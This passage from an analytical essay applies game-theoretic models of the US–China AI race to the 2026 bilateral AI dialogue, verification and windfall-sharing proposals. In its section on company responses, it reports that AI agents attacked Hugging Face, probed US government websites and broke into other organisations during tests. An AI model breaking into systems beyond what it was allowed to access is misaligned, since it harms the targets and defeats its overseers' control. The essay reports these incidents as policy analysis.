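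An example with invented payoffs shows why the two models disagree. Winning safely is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C. A racing state that finishes first causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time, while a state that pauses never does. If both states make the same choice, each finishes first half the time, but a state that races alone finishes first 90 per cent of the time. The table gives one state's expected payoff.

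| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135C |
| State races | 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If the rival pauses, the state should pause too when C is above about 2, but if the rival races, the state should pause only when C is above about 22. The second threshold is higher because a state that pauses alone lowers the chance of a catastrophe only from 15 to 13.5 per cent and gives up most of its chance of winning.

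When C is between 2 and 22, the state's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If C is 3, the state should pause only if it thinks the rival is at least 67 per cent likely to pause. If C is 10, a 14 per cent chance is enough. In this version, greater danger makes a pause easier because the states need less trust in each other.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 15 per cent whatever either state does. Every cell in the table then contains −0.15C, so C has no effect on the choice. Racing is worth 0.34 more than pausing whether the rival races or not, so both states race even if the catastrophe is extinction.

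Reality is probably somewhere in between, because a careful project may still lose control of its AI. The next table varies the remaining risk of losing control when a state that pauses still finishes first.

| Risk if a pausing state finishes first | Mutual pause holds if C is above | Pausing against a racer pays if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 22 |
| 5% | 3.2 | 33 |
| 10% | 7.0 | 67 |
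| 15% | Never | Never |

Whether the shared danger slows the race or drives it therefore depends mainly on how much safer AI becomes when a state slows down, which is a technical question. OpenAI found that ordinary safeguards could reduce its models' break-ins more than 100-fold, which suggests that care can make a large difference today. But if controlling superintelligence takes decades of research, a pause of a few months would hardly reduce the risk, and the race would look more like Tan's.

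### Before the race and during it

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, combines parts of both results. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both incur an expected loss, c. If only one accelerates, the other still finishes first with probability x, which is less than one half.

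If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither accelerated. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. With A at 1, B at 0 and x at 0.1, mutual restraint becomes stable when c is above 0.4.

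The harm c affects a country's choice only if its rival is holding back. Once the rival accelerates, the country suffers c whatever it does, just as in Tan's model. Shared danger can therefore preserve existing restraint, but it can't stop a race that has begun. Tan similarly says that the RAND report deals with the time before the race and his own model with a race already under way.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, earning something from ordinary AI in each round. Suppose the expected gain from accelerating exceeds c by 0.2. If AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable only if countries earn more than 0.2 extra per round from it. If the chance is 10 per cent, they need to earn only about 0.02 extra. An agreement is therefore easier to keep while AGI still seems distant. Each country can also threaten to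 accelerate permanently if the other cheats, but only if it can detect cheating.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds sabotage to the race. In its first model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other. The prospect of "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike strengthen that incentive. Cooperation against the spread of AGI becomes possible when Root adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control. Repeated play makes cooperation harder in Root's model, although it helped in the earlier RAND report, so a long competition does not by itself lead rivals to cooperate.

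### How companies responded to the incidents

Tan predicts that "warning shots", disasters too small to threaten humanity, will not slow the race unless they change what the competitors stand to gain or lose. The attack on Hugging Face and the incidents around it were fairly mild warning shots.

Some companies did slow down. OpenAI followed its two-week pause in August with another in late September, when AP reported that it had paused training its latest models after its agents probed American government websites. Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations during tests, said in August that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

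Tan's model allows for these pauses, even though the companies stopped while their rivals carried on. A company whose agents break into someone else's network may face lawsuits, investigations and angry customers that its competitors don't, so these private losses don't cancel. The pauses are therefore better evidence that companies respond to harm they will be blamed for than that they would stop to prevent a catastrophe that everyone shares. They were also unilateral and temporary, and none committed a government to anything.

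The American government was less willing to slow down. In late September, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 19 November, he told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that his government opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reported. SI, short for superintelligence, is his preferred term for AI. In the same speech, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said "we have to be careful".

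Both Roussel's model and the RAND report predict that a leader who thinks AI is almost completely good will race, because he will assign a low value to C. Tan's model predicts that he will race whatever value he assigns to C. Trump's conduct fits all three, so we can't use it to decide which is right. A better test would be whether a government that feared a catastrophe chose to stop.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

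In late September, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing called them an "AI Dialogue". In its announcement, the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

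In October, Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported experts' views on what the channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other and assign technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said news of an incident involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

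Such a channel could let Washington warn Beijing about an escaped AI before China retaliated. But a government can't report what its companies haven't noticed, and OpenAI didn't notice the Hugging Face attack at first. China might also think the warning was an excuse.

The plans became somewhat more specific in November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This could reduce Tan's saviour premium, because each side would have less reason to deploy first for the sake of safety if it knew that the other tested its models well.

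Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But in the Chinese state news agency's vaguer account, as Rediff relays it, Xi said that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a further agreement on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that commits neither side to anything specific.

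Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that the two governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel on the day of the meeting. They were also still competing. Washington had just tightened its chip export controls, and four days earlier it had signed a declaration with nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom, on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains.

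Nothing the two governments announced limits how fast either may develop AI. Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, said after the September summit that it might already have achieved close to the most that current relations allowed. He thought the United States had the advantage but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. In the models, restraint is hardest for closely matched rivals. The dialogue could still matter later. Abraham and colleagues think cooperation requires both governments to share an assessment of the danger, and regular talks are one way to reach it.

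### What verification would have to achieve

If the two governments did agree to limit AI, each would want proof that the other was complying. In the example, a mutual pause fails when C is 1, because racing alone is worth 0.63 and pausing only 0.5. If inspectors caught a cheater early enough for its rival to resume the race on equal terms, both states would race and the cheater would get 0.275. Cheating is therefore worse than pausing if the chance of being caught this early is above about 37 per cent. Verification can be imperfect, but it has to detect cheating before the cheater builds an unbeatable lead.

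Tan suggests hardware-level monitoring of computing and independent safety audits. But better algorithms make a fixed limit on computing less useful each year. If their efficiency triples annually, a training run that needs 90,000 chips today will need 30,000 next year and 10,000 the year after. A long pause would therefore require tightening the limit over time or restricting research itself.

Tan thinks good verification would calm the early part of a race, because a leader that knows its rival is years away from deploying AGI can spend more time on safety. But near the end, a follower that learns through verification that the leader is about to deploy a safe AGI may rush out an unsafe one to avoid defeat. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous.

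The best inspections would therefore reveal whether a state was keeping its promises and little else. For example, a monitoring device might confirm that a data centre had not trained a model above an agreed size, without revealing how good its existing models were. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust, which two hostile states would need before they let inspectors in.

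### What sharing the gains would have to achieve

Besides using verification to make cheating harder, states can make it less attractive by agreeing to share the gains from AGI. Tan favours a "windfall clause", an agreement that the winner will give the loser part of its gains. The next table adds this clause to the example, again assuming that a pausing state never causes a catastrophe.

| Loser's share of a safe win | Mutual pause holds if C is above | Pausing against a racer pays if C is above |
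|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 22 |
| 25% | 0.7 | 11 |
| 40% | 0 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

With a 40 per cent share, neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause, even if it cares little about a catastrophe. If the risk is 15 per cent whatever the states do, only an equal split removes the incentive to race. Tan's own model requires a slightly smaller share for the follower because deployment is expensive. The follower would need 37.5 per cent with the earlier figures, where D is 10, and about 48 per cent if D is 100.

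The winner would have to hand over a large part of its gains just when nobody could force it to, which is the commitment problem again. A share that the follower can defend by itself is more credible. Suppose the follower's nuclear deterrent lets it keep something worth 0.4 even if it loses the race, without reducing the winner's payoff. The two thresholds in the example then fall from 2 and 22 to about 0.8 and 13. This makes restraint easier, though less so than an equal division would. A leader that tries to overcome its rival's deterrent therefore gives that rival a stronger reason to race.

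Tan also proposes that the leader deposit money before deploying an AGI and forfeit it if the deployment lacks an independent safety certificate. To match the harm to both states, the deposit would have to be twice D, which he admits is impossible if D represents global ruin. He thinks a smaller deposit would still help. A government could require one from its own companies, but no authority could collect one from the United States or China.

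Sharing would have to cover security as well as money. Half the income from superintelligence would be worth little to a Chinese government that expected the United States to use the same system to overthrow it.
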